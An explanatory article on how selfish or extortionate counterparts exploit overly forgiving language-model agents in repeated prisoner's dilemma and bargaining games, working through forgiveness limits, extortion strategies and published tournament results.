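# How selfish and adversarial counterparts exploit generous, forgiving language-model agents

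## What it means for an agent to be exploitable

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as words. People and companies have begun to use such agents to shop, bargain and settle disputes for them. An agent used this way is a delegate, and the person or company it acts for is its principal. A delegate is exploitable to the extent that a counterpart can take advantage of it in a way that harms the principal, benefits the counterpart, or usually both. Much of the research on this uses small games played for points instead of money, in which researchers can count exactly who gained what.

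Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives a simple case. Two players meet for ten rounds. In each round both choose, at the same moment, between options with the neutral labels J and F. If both choose J they get 3 points each, and if both choose F they get 1 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose J gets nothing and the other gets 5. This is how the game stands when the model has to make its seventh choice:

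| Round | Agent | Counterpart | Points in the round | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | J | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| 2 | J | J | 3–3 | 6–6 |
| 3 | J | J | 3–3 | 9–9 |
| 4 | J | J | 3–3 | 12–12 |
| 5 | J | F | 0–5 | 12–17 |
| 6 | J | F | 0–5 | 12–22 |

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, chose J again, on the grounds that cooperation "benefits us both in the long run". If the counterpart keeps choosing F to the end, an agent that sticks with J finishes with 12 points to the counterpart's 42, and one that switches to F in round 7 finishes with 16 to the counterpart's 26. Sticking with J therefore leaves the agent with 4 fewer points and the counterpart with 16 more.

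The exchange is atypical of Opus 4.6, which cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of its opponents' defections across all of Affonso's cooperation games.

### The game and the players

The game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. J stands for cooperating and F for defecting. Game theorists call the four payoffs T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, and the conventional values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

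| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Repetition changes the incentives, because the other player may punish a defection in later rounds. How much that threat matters depends on the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. In a game with a known last round, like Affonso's 10-round game, nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and under strict game theory, reasoning backward from there leads to defection in every round. People and many models do not play this way.

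Studies throughout this literature use two fixed strategies as benchmarks. Always-defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and then copies the other player's previous move. It is the simplest reciprocator, a player that cooperates with cooperators and stops cooperating with defectors. When the two meet for ten rounds, tit-for-tat loses the first 0–5 and draws the other nine 1–1, so it finishes 9–14. Tit-for-tat can never finish ahead of its opponent, because it defects only in answer to a defection.

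Chat models enter the game with habits from their earlier training. After learning to predict text, they usually go through preference training. People, or a second model that imitates their judgements, rate possible answers, and the model is trained to favour the highly rated ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters tend to like agreeable answers, so a model rewarded for agreeableness may also give way to its counterpart in a game. Affonso thinks this kind of training shapes how cooperative a model is, but concedes that observing finished models cannot identify the cause.

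### Four kinds of softness

The word "soft" covers several habits, and a model can have one without the others.

One way an agent can be exploited is by cooperating first. If it cooperates with a stranger in round 1, an opponent that always defects takes 5 points. An agent that never defects first is usually called "nice", and *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) scores this trait as 1 or 0 for each game. Niceness alone does little harm, because an agent that stops cooperating after the first defection loses only one round.

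Forgiving a defection is separate from being nice. In a tournament described in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, wrote that it had just scored 0 to its opponent's 5, then cooperated again to try to build a longer relationship. The opponent was a program that chose at random, so cooperating could not influence it. Against such a program, cooperating scores an average of 1.5 points a round, while defecting scores 3. A model can also be nice without being forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept defecting against an agent that had defected once and cooperated in every round after that.

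The forgiveness rate is the probability that an agent cooperates right after the other side defects. Tit-for-tat has a rate of zero by this definition, although the older literature calls it forgiving because it resumes cooperation as soon as its partner does. Studies also differ in which rounds they count. Affonso includes every round that follows an opponent's defection, while Payne and Alloui-Cros separate rounds where the agent had itself cooperated from those where both had defected. Claude 3 Haiku's rate was 63 per cent after it had cooperated and 40 per cent after both had defected, so a forgiveness rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rounds it covers.

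An agent can also concede too much in bargaining. For example, a delegate selling a used car might settle at $6,500 because the buyer keeps pressing, when its principal would accept $6,000 and the buyer would pay $10,000. The surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, is $4,000, and the delegate has kept $500 of it. Affonso reports that models which cooperate a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma do not demand less when they bargain, and treats the two as unrelated. That claim is stronger than the evidence, which comes from games between sixteen mostly cheaper models and does not include the four that cooperate about 70 per cent of the time.

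The last habit is believing false claims. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had two players divide coins after each drew a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin was worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had rock, and its opponent, who had scissors, told it that scissors beats rock and that the opponent should therefore get the coins. The model accepted. An agent that believes this need not be especially generous. Giving the coins to whoever values them more serves both players best over many rounds, and the agent is wrong only about which player that is.

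In practice, these habits are mixed together. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which uses a variant of the board game Diplomacy, describes its language-model player as "extremely dovish and credulous". The player disarmed next to openly aggressive neighbours and kept believing that their motives were peaceful. It also moved its units badly, a weakness separate from its softness.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the payoff gap, the counterpart's total minus the agent's. In the opening game it is 10 points after six rounds. This measure is flawed because the counterpart's gain and the agent's loss are different sizes. An agent that cooperates with always-defect for ten rounds loses 0–50, a gap of 50 points, but defecting throughout would have earned it only 10 points.

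Measures based only on how the exploiter fares have a similar weakness. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, two exploiters together conquer more of the map than one does alone, but the exploitability score falls because they must split the gains and the score uses the less successful exploiter's advantage.

Those 10 points are the agent's loss against the best reply, which is the most it could have scored against that same counterpart minus what it did score. For tit-for-tat against always-defect, the loss is one point. This measure is close to what a principal wants to know, but it also counts restraint as a loss. Two unconditional cooperators finish 30–30 with no score gap, and neither has been exploited, but each shows a loss of 20 because it could have scored 50 by defecting throughout. The reasoning model in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) did not show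 this restraint. In a game against an opponent that always cooperated, its probability of defecting rose sharply once it had identified what kind of opponent it faced.

A harder test is to train an opponent against the agent. Researchers freeze the agent, train a second model to maximize only its own points, and track the frozen agent's score. The opponent came up with the claim about scissors during this kind of training, without anyone writing it. It is easier to show with this test that an agent is exploitable than that it is safe, because exploitation may appear only after long training. Piche and colleagues saw exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B begin after roughly 50 training steps. For GPT-5 nano, in a single run, it began after roughly 150, so a test that stopped at 100 would have missed it.

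The test also doesn't find the worst that an opponent could do to the agent. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent that does best for itself also hurts the agent most. In the prisoner's dilemma, these can be different opponents. Over ten rounds, the most profitable play against tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which scores 32 to tit-for-tat's 27. Always-defect hurts tit-for-tat most, holding it to 9, but earns only 14 for itself, so a selfish learner has no reason to play that way. Piche and colleagues accordingly offer no worst-case guarantee, and say that one is not straightforward to define for games of this sort.

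Finally, an agent can disappear from a population under selection. Payne and Alloui-Cros begin with 24 players, two copies of each of twelve strategies, and let everyone play everyone. They divide each strategy's average score per move by the mean over all strategies, square the result, multiply it by the number of copies and round to a whole number. A strategy that scores 30 per cent below the mean goes from two copies to 0.98, which rounds to one, and then to 0.49, which rounds to none. (A last adjustment keeps the total at 24.)

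Selection can eliminate an agent whose average score is close to a survivor's. When the continuation probability was 0.25, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini averaged 2.171 points a move and Google's gemini-2.5-flash averaged 2.207. The OpenAI model was extinct by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. The averages are probably so close because they cover different periods. The OpenAI model collected its points while cooperators remained, and Gemini's figure includes later phases among defectors, when most rounds yielded 1 point.

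The gap and the total can give equally conflicting results. Suppose tit-for-tat and always-defect each play ten rounds against the same four partners. Three partners play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and the fourth always defects.

| Partner | Tit-for-tat's result | Always-defect's result |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three last-round defectors | 27–32 | 14–9 |
| One always-defect | 9–14 | 10–10 |
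| Own points in total | 90 | 52 |

Tit-for-tat scores lower than every partner it meets, yet its total is 38 points higher than that of the defector, which never loses a match. Against four partners that always defect, tit-for-tat earns 36 points and the defector earns 40, so even an agent's total score depends as much on its partners as on the agent itself.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-examines the scores from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament, in which fifteen programs played matches of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat came first on points, with an average of 504 a match, but won no matches. The program that won the most matches, twelve, came eleventh on points with 328. For a principal who wants to make money rather than beat each supplier, total points are a better guide than matches won.

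### Low scores with other causes

A model may play badly because it has misread the game. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, an early Meta model, play 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected. With only the last ten rounds in its prompt, the model settled on defection. With the full history, it defected at first, then drifted back towards cooperation, and cooperated every time after round 50. A kind disposition cannot be the whole explanation, since the same model defected steadily when given a shorter history. The researchers attribute the behaviour to both a bias towards cooperation and trouble with long prompts. They also tested their models on the rules, the history and the current score. Llama 2 did poorly on questions about totals until the prompt supplied the running sums.

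Perfect cooperation is suspicious for the same reason. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in every round, whether it kept the same partner or partners were shuffled. People's cooperation fell from 56 per cent with a fixed partner to 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. The model could equally well be a very kind player or one that pays no attention to whom it is facing.

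The software around the model can also distort a score. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the simulation enters a defection whenever it fails twice to read a valid move in the model's reply, so a confused model can appear to be defecting deliberately. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes keeping the payoffs fixed while varying the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the memory, and running each version thirty times. If a loss appears under some wordings but not others, the prompt is a more likely cause than the model's character.

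Some agents give points away because researchers instructed them to, so their generosity reflects the instruction. Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025) prompt models to act out Myers-Briggs personality types in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, and *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) assigns its agents cooperative, neutral or aggressive attitudes.

The clearest case comes from the coin game, where Piche and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and others to maximise only their own. When the two types met, the cooperative agents averaged 17.5 a round and the selfish ones 50.6. Their combined 68.1 was still more than the 55 that two selfish agents make together, so the cooperative agent met its training goal better by giving in than it would have by turning selfish too. A principal who wanted the agent to earn coins for them would still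 call this exploitation.

It therefore matters what goal the experimenters gave the agent. Fontana and colleagues told their models to get as many points as possible in the long run, and Payne and Alloui-Cros told theirs to maximise their total score, so a needless loss in those games is a failure at the task. Affonso describes prompts made up of the rules, the history and a request for a move, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.6, which was behind 12–22 in round 7, was trying to maximise its own points.

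## How much forgiveness a strategy can afford

An agent trying to maximise its own points should sometimes forgive a defection, because some defections are mistakes and repeated retaliation loses both sides points. But if it forgives too often, a selfish counterpart earns more by defecting than by cooperating. With the usual payoffs, this happens when the agent forgives more than about a third of defections, however long the game lasts.

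### The case for forgiving

After tit-for-tat won his first tournament, Robert Axelrod circulated the results and invited entries for a second. He received sixty-two programs from people who knew they had to beat tit-for-tat, and it won again. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) attributed its success to four traits. Tit-for-tat is nice (it never defects first), provocable (it answers a defection at once), forgiving (it resumes cooperation when the other side does), and simple enough for the other side to understand.

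Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. One of its opponents there, Tester, defected in the first round to test whether the other program would retaliate. If it did, Tester cooperated and then played tit-for-tat. If not, Tester soon began defecting every other round. Against this pattern, tit-for-two-tats never retaliates, because the defections are never consecutive, and it averages 1.5 points a round to its opponent's 4.

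How much leniency helps a strategy depends on the other players. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

The stronger argument for forgiveness comes from accidents, which Axelrod's main tournaments left out. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and their scores keep alternating between 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 each instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, where each scores 1. Over a long enough match, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average of 2.25 each. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because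 the effects of each one last longer.

Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by cooperating after a defection with probability q. A mistake then sets off (1 − q)/q retaliations on average, which is nine if q is 0.1 and two if q is a third. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985), Per Molander worked out how large q can safely be. In the simulated evolution Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran for *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), defectors took over first, then a strategy close to tit-for-tat displaced them, and finally generous tit-for-tat with a q of about a third displaced that strategy.

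An agent may need to be more forgiving when it deals with several partners at once. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) studied players whose experience with one partner affects how they treat another. A single defection can then spread to people who had nothing to do with it.

### Where the limit comes from

Suppose an agent cooperates in the first round, always cooperates after the other side cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability q. After each round, another follows with probability d. A counterpart that always cooperates earns R, or 3 points, per round.

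Suppose the counterpart defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains T − R, which is 2 points, in the round where it defects. If there is a next round, the agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the counterpart then gets S instead of R, a loss of 3. By the round after that, the agent has seen a cooperative move and the episode is over. The defection does not pay if

T − R ≤ d(1 − q)(R − S), which rearranges to **q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(d(R − S))**.

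Now suppose the counterpart never stops defecting. It gains the same T − R in the first round. In each later round the agent cooperates with probability q, so the counterpart averages qT + (1 − q)P, which falls short of R by R − P − q(T − P). The expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d). Permanent defection does not pay if

T − R ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × [R − P − q(T − P)], which rearranges to **q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(d(T − P))**.

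When d is 1 the game has no end, and the comparison is between long-run averages. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the limits are:

| Continuation probability d | Expected rounds | Highest q at which a single defection does not pay | Highest q at which permanent defection does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | none | none |

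The last three rows match the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, who ended a match after each round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent. Their generous tit-for-tat program forgave 10 per cent of defections, which in the middle condition is just under the level at which a counterpart would gain by defecting. In the shortest matches (d = 0.25), a counterpart gains by defecting even against strict tit-for-tat, because it expects 5.33 points if it always defects and 4 if it always cooperates. Tit-for-tat deters permanent defection only if d is at least a half, and a single defection only if d is at least two thirds.

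An agent has to stay under the lower of the two limits, which with these payoffs is always the limit for a single defection. A researcher who tests an agent only against always-defect can therefore mistake an exploitable agent for a safe one. In a very long game against an agent with q = 0.4, always-defect averages 2.6 per round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a counterpart that defects every other round gets 5 when it defects and an average of 1.2 when it cooperates, so it averages 3.1 per round, more than it would get by always cooperating.

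Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, proved a general result that yields both limits. Any nice strategy that looks back only one round can be tested against just two opponents. One always defects. The other defects, then cooperates until both sides have cooperated in the same round, then defects again. If both opponents earn less than R a round, no opponent, however long its memory, can do better than by cooperating throughout. Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy with this property a partner.

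For an agent well past the limit, take q = 0.63, which is about how often Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after an opponent had defected on it. Once the first round is over, a permanent defector earns 0.63 × 5 + 0.37 × 1 = 3.52 a round, and the forgiver earns 0.37. (Allowing for Claude 3 Haiku's lower rate after mutual defection brings the defector down to about 3.06, still slightly better than cooperating.)

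The forgiver loses only 1 point with each act of forgiveness, and the defector gains 4. The forgiver loses more because a selfish counterpart no longer has a reason to cooperate. At d = 0.9, such a counterpart would cooperate with an agent that forgives a fifth of defections, and each side could expect 30 points. Against the agent with q = 0.63, it always defects and expects 36.7 points, while the agent expects 3.3.

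### Extortion

A counterpart can profit without always defecting. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) identified what they called extortionate strategies, which hold the other player to a fixed, unequal share of the gains from cooperation. If the extortioner chooses a factor of 3, for example, its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the other player's gain, whatever the other player does.

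In their example the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after both defected. These four numbers fix a relation between the two players' scores because, over a long match, a player must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. Let *a* be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, *b* the share in which only the extortioner does, and *c* the share in which only the other player does. Equal switching by the extortioner then means (2/13)*a* + (1/2)*b* = (7/26)*c*, or 4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*. The extortioner's average score minus 1 is 2*a* − *b* + 4*c*, and the other player's average score minus 1 is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Because 4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*, the first expression is exactly three times the second.

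The other player can still affect the total the two players earn. It does best by cooperating in every round, which gives it 1.91 points and the extortioner 3.73. If it always defects, both get 1. Press and Dyson simulated a player that kept adjusting its strategy in small steps to raise its own score, against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the adapting player ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94.

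How well extortion works depends on how forgiving the target is. The next table gives long-run points per round, with the counterpart's score first and the agent's second:

| Counterpart's play | Forgives everything (q = 1) | q = 0.63 | q = 1/3 | Tit-for-tat (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 – 3 | 3 – 3 | 3 – 3 | 3 – 3 |
| Always defects | 5 – 0 | 3.52 – 0.37 | 2.33 – 0.67 | 1 – 1 |
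| Defects every other round | 4 – 1.5 | 3.45 – 1.87 | 3 – 2.17 | 2.5 – 2.5 |
| Extorts with a factor of 3 | 3.73 – 1.91 | 3.29 – 1.76 | 2.62 – 1.54 | 1 – 1 |

At q = 1/3, none of these ways of exploiting the agent earns the counterpart more than the 3 points it would get by cooperating. This protects the agent only if the counterpart is willing to change its behaviour. Against an extortioner that never changes, the agent gets 1.54 instead of the 1.91 it would get by giving in. Tit-for-tat does even worse, because the pair ends up in permanent mutual defection.

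Press and Dyson compare playing against an extortioner to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner might notice and lower its demand. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, the other player only loses points by refusing.

People often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe and colleagues describe an experiment that matched human players with extortionate and generous programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents in every game, but the generous programs earned more on average because people became more cooperative over time only when playing against generous programs. When experimenters told players they were facing a computer program, the difference in cooperation disappeared. Resentment of unfair treatment seems to have protected people here,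 and an agent that cares only about its own score would lack this protection.

### Generosity in a population

The limits so far apply to one agent facing one counterpart. In a population where players copy whoever is scoring well, a strategy also has to avoid scoring too far below the strategies it meets.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this case mathematically and by simulation. They call a strategy generous if it settles into full cooperation with others of its kind and bears the larger part of the loss when cooperation with another strategy breaks down. Such a strategy can never outscore an opponent, but it did very well in all but the smallest populations. When new strategies could be any that depend only on the previous round, the simulated population spent more than a hundred times as long near the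 most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Extortion succeeded only in very small populations. Two extortioners earn only the payoff for mutual defection when they meet, so extortion does badly as soon as it becomes common.

Stewart and Plotkin add that the winners are "not too generous", and their formula quantifies this. In a large population, a generous strategy resists replacement only if its opponent loses at least half as much as it does. In their main simulations, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. By the pairwise limits, an agent in that game could forgive up to 67 per cent of defections before an opponent could gain by defecting. To resist replacement, it can forgive only about 29 per cent. An agent at the 67 per cent limit leaves a permanent defector with 2 points a round, the same as a cooperator would get, but scores −0.67 itself. The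 29 per cent figure assumes that scores only weakly influence who copies whom, so it is more a guide to direction than a precise threshold.

Hilbe and colleagues contrast partners with what a later review by Hilbe and others calls rivals, strategies that never score less than their opponent. A rival has to defect in the first round and keep defecting after mutual defection, so two rivals earn 1 point each per round. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, so no strategy can be both if the game has some chance of ending after each round. In a game without end, a single round doesn't affect the average score, and tit-for-tat and CAPRI are both partners and rivals. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* presents CAPRI, which bases each move on the previous three rounds.

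### Yielding and refusing

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would agree on which outcome is cooperative, and any departure from it is a defection. Cooperation is harder to identify in bargaining, because two agents may each propose a fair deal and still disagree.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two agents each choose between two deals and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first deal pays 4 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the second pays 2 to each. An agent that wants the largest total will consider the first deal fair, while one that cares most about whoever gets least will consider the second fair. If the two agents hold these different principles and neither gives way, both get nothing.

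An agent could be more flexible and accept either deal. Suppose that two flexible agents toss a coin, for an average of 3 and 1.5:

| | Second agent insists on 2 – 2 | Second agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent insists on 4 – 1** | 0 – 0 | 4 – 1 |
| **First agent is flexible** | 2 – 2 | 3 – 1.5 |

Flexibility avoids the zero but invites the other side to insist. With these numbers, either agent does better by insisting only if it thinks the chance that the other is flexible is above two thirds. Below that, it should be flexible and accept that stubborn counterparts will get their way. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness, and they don't think that better design can remove it. (The choice comes up again one level higher, when principals decide what kind of delegate to send.)

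In tests with trained agents, algorithms that cooperated reliably in the prisoner's dilemma, even with partners trained separately, often failed in bargaining games when the two sides had learned different ideas of fairness. In one game, agents mistook the other side's idea of fairness for defection and punished it. The researchers then built an agent that checks, before punishing its opponent, whether the opponent is following another fairness principle on an approved list. If so, the agent picks again from the list instead of punishing it. Two agents of this kind failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But when one agent had two principles on its list and its opponent had only one, the first agent ended up following the opponent's principle.

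The list of fair rules limits the damage. Suppose two agents must choose between a deal that pays them 15 and 10 and one that pays them 1 and 11. The second agent prefers the second deal, but it has a smaller total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off agent with less. It can't be justified by any rule that treats the two agents alike. An agent can therefore be flexible about which fair rule to follow and still turn down a demand that no fair rule supports.

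### What the theory assumes

These calculations assume that the payoffs are known, and the limits are sensitive to them. If the reward for defecting on a cooperator rises from 5 to 5.5, the limit on q in an endless game falls from 0.33 to 0.17. An agent buying from a supplier rarely knows how much the supplier would save by cutting corners, or how likely they are to deal again. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic.

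The formulas also assume that the agent's strategy is fixed, with the same q after every defection. A language model that can see the whole history need not behave that way. Suppose an agent forgives the first defection in a match and never forgives another. Its measured forgiveness rate could be 50 per cent or more in a short match, yet even in a long one only a single defection goes unpunished, which does the agent little harm. The danger is an agent that keeps forgiving. Theorists have begun to study strategies with longer memory. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) work out which strategies are partners when players respond to several past rounds instead of one.

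Finally, the players in these models cannot talk. A counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma can show regret only by cooperating, which loses it points if the agent retaliates. A counterpart that can talk can apologise, blame a technical fault or promise not to defect again, all without losing points. Suppose an agent forgives 20 per cent of unexplained defections but 60 per cent of those that come with an apology. A selfish counterpart will always apologise, so 60 per cent is the rate to compare with the limit.

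## Tournaments and mixed populations

In the tournaments that researchers have run with language models, players see only one another's moves, so they cannot apologise or make promises. The results show how forgiving the models are in practice and how much they lose by forgiving. In long matches the losses have mostly been small. In very short ones a cooperative model died out, although its forgiveness contributed little to that outcome.

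### Seven evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of five phases each. Six began with two language models and ten classic programs, with two copies of each, which made 24 players and 276 matches per phase. After each phase, strategies gained or lost places according to the square of their relative score.

Three of the ten programs were versions of tit-for-tat: the strict one, the generous one, and a suspicious one that defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after scoring 3 or 5 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. A Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best reply to the most likely one. Gradual answers each new defection with a longer run of defections, and Prober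 defects early to test how its opponent responds. Alternator changes its move every round, and Random cooperates or defects with equal probability.

Before each move, the models read the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after that round, and up to 20 rounds of history. They then wrote out their reasons and chose. The seventh tournament had 20 players: four copies each of the Bayesian program, Random and three models.

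| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation, OpenAI / Google | Final places, OpenAI / Google | Most successful others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 81% / 63% | 2 / 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift 6; grim trigger 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 80% / 47% | 2 / 2 | Tit-for-tat 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 88% / 85% | 3 / 2 | Bayesian 7 |
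| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 87% / 77% | 2 / 2 | All level on 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 95.7% / 2.2% | 0 / 16 | Suspicious tit-for-tat 8 |
| The same, with a Random player added each phase | 10% | 87% / 84% | 2 / 3 | Bayesian 4; generous tit-for-tat 4 |
| The same two and Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 96% / 93% | 3 / 6 (of 20) | Bayesian 6; Claude 5 |

OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in every tournament, but this did it little harm outside the 75 per cent condition. In the five other tournaments with 24 players, the two companies' models scored within 0.13 points a move of each other, and the largest gap was in OpenAI's favour. In the tournament with GPT-4o-mini and a 10 per cent chance of ending, OpenAI's model gained a place, while Gemini neither gained nor lost one.

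When Payne and Alloui-Cros repeatedly added a Random player to a tournament, generous tit-for-tat doubled its number of places, while strict tit-for-tat stayed at two. This fits the theoretical case for forgiveness, which is strongest when some defections are not deliberate. Both models also forgave more in that tournament than in the ordinary tournament with the same chance of ending.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so a difference of one or two places in the rankings means little. The models were also small and cheap, and their developers have since replaced them.

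### Why GPT-4o-mini died out

Matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, so they lasted 1.33 rounds on average and three in four stopped after the first. A player's score therefore depended almost entirely on its opening move.

The next table shows estimates of what each opening was worth as the population changed. The estimates assume that Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat always opened by defecting, that Random did so half the time, and that all other players opened by cooperating.

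| Phase | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | Suspicious tit-for-tat | All others | Points for opening with cooperation | Points for opening with defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Gemini earned nearly twice as much as GPT-4o-mini while both models were in the population, but the last two phases, when only defectors were left, pulled its average down. Over the phases each model played, the estimated averages are 2.4 for Gemini and 2.1 for GPT-4o-mini, close to the 2.207 and 2.171 that Payne and Alloui-Cros report.

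Forgiveness played almost no part in this. GPT-4o-mini defected only five times in the tournament, each time in reply to a defection, and its reported forgiveness rate of 16.7 per cent is consistent with forgiving once in six opportunities. Tit-for-tat disappeared in the same phase as GPT-4o-mini, and grim trigger, which never forgives, disappeared one phase later. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which differs from tit-for-tat only in its opening move, finished with a third of the places.

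GPT-4o-mini made the mistake of cooperating first with strangers it would probably never meet again. Its prompt included the 75 per cent chance of the match ending and an instruction to maximise its total score. In one explanation it cited that chance but cooperated anyway because this "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds". Gemini usually drew the opposite conclusion. Payne and Alloui-Cros examined a tenth of the explanations from all the tournaments, and in this condition they found only one where Gemini mentioned the chance of ending and still cooperated. In that case it had calculated that the match would last four rounds.

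A principal who sent GPT-4o-mini into one-off deals would have lost money because the model was nice. But it is hard to attribute this behavior to kindness, since the model explained it with a poor argument about how to score points.

### Measured forgiveness

Payne and Alloui-Cros also counted how often each model cooperated right after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. The last column gives the highest rate of such cooperation at which an opponent would gain nothing from a single defection, as calculated in the previous section.

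| Tournament | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | – | 26% |
| 25% | 18.5% | 1.7% | – | 11% |
| 75% | 16.7% | 0% | – | none |
| 10%, Random player added | 23.4% | 11.0% | – | 26% |
| 10%, three models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% | 26% |

Gemini stayed under the limit wherever there was one. Claude 3 Haiku was far above it, and GPT-4o-mini exceeded it in two tournaments.

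For GPT-4o-mini, though, the comparison is misleading. The limit assumes that an agent resumes cooperation as soon as the other side does, and GPT-4o-mini often didn't. In the three-model tournament, after it had defected on a cooperator, it went back to cooperating only 32 per cent of the time. Call this rate of return r, the forgiveness rate q and the continuation probability d. A counterpart that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points, and while it waits for the agent to come round it can expect to lose

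3d(1 − q) / (1 − d(1 − r)).

The expected loss from defecting against GPT-4o-mini is 3.6 points, which is more than the gain. In the 25 per cent tournament the loss is 2.7 points, still more than the gain. Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation 65 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected loss to 1.5 points, less than the gain. Of the three models, only Claude was forgiving enough for a counterpart to gain by defecting in a long game.

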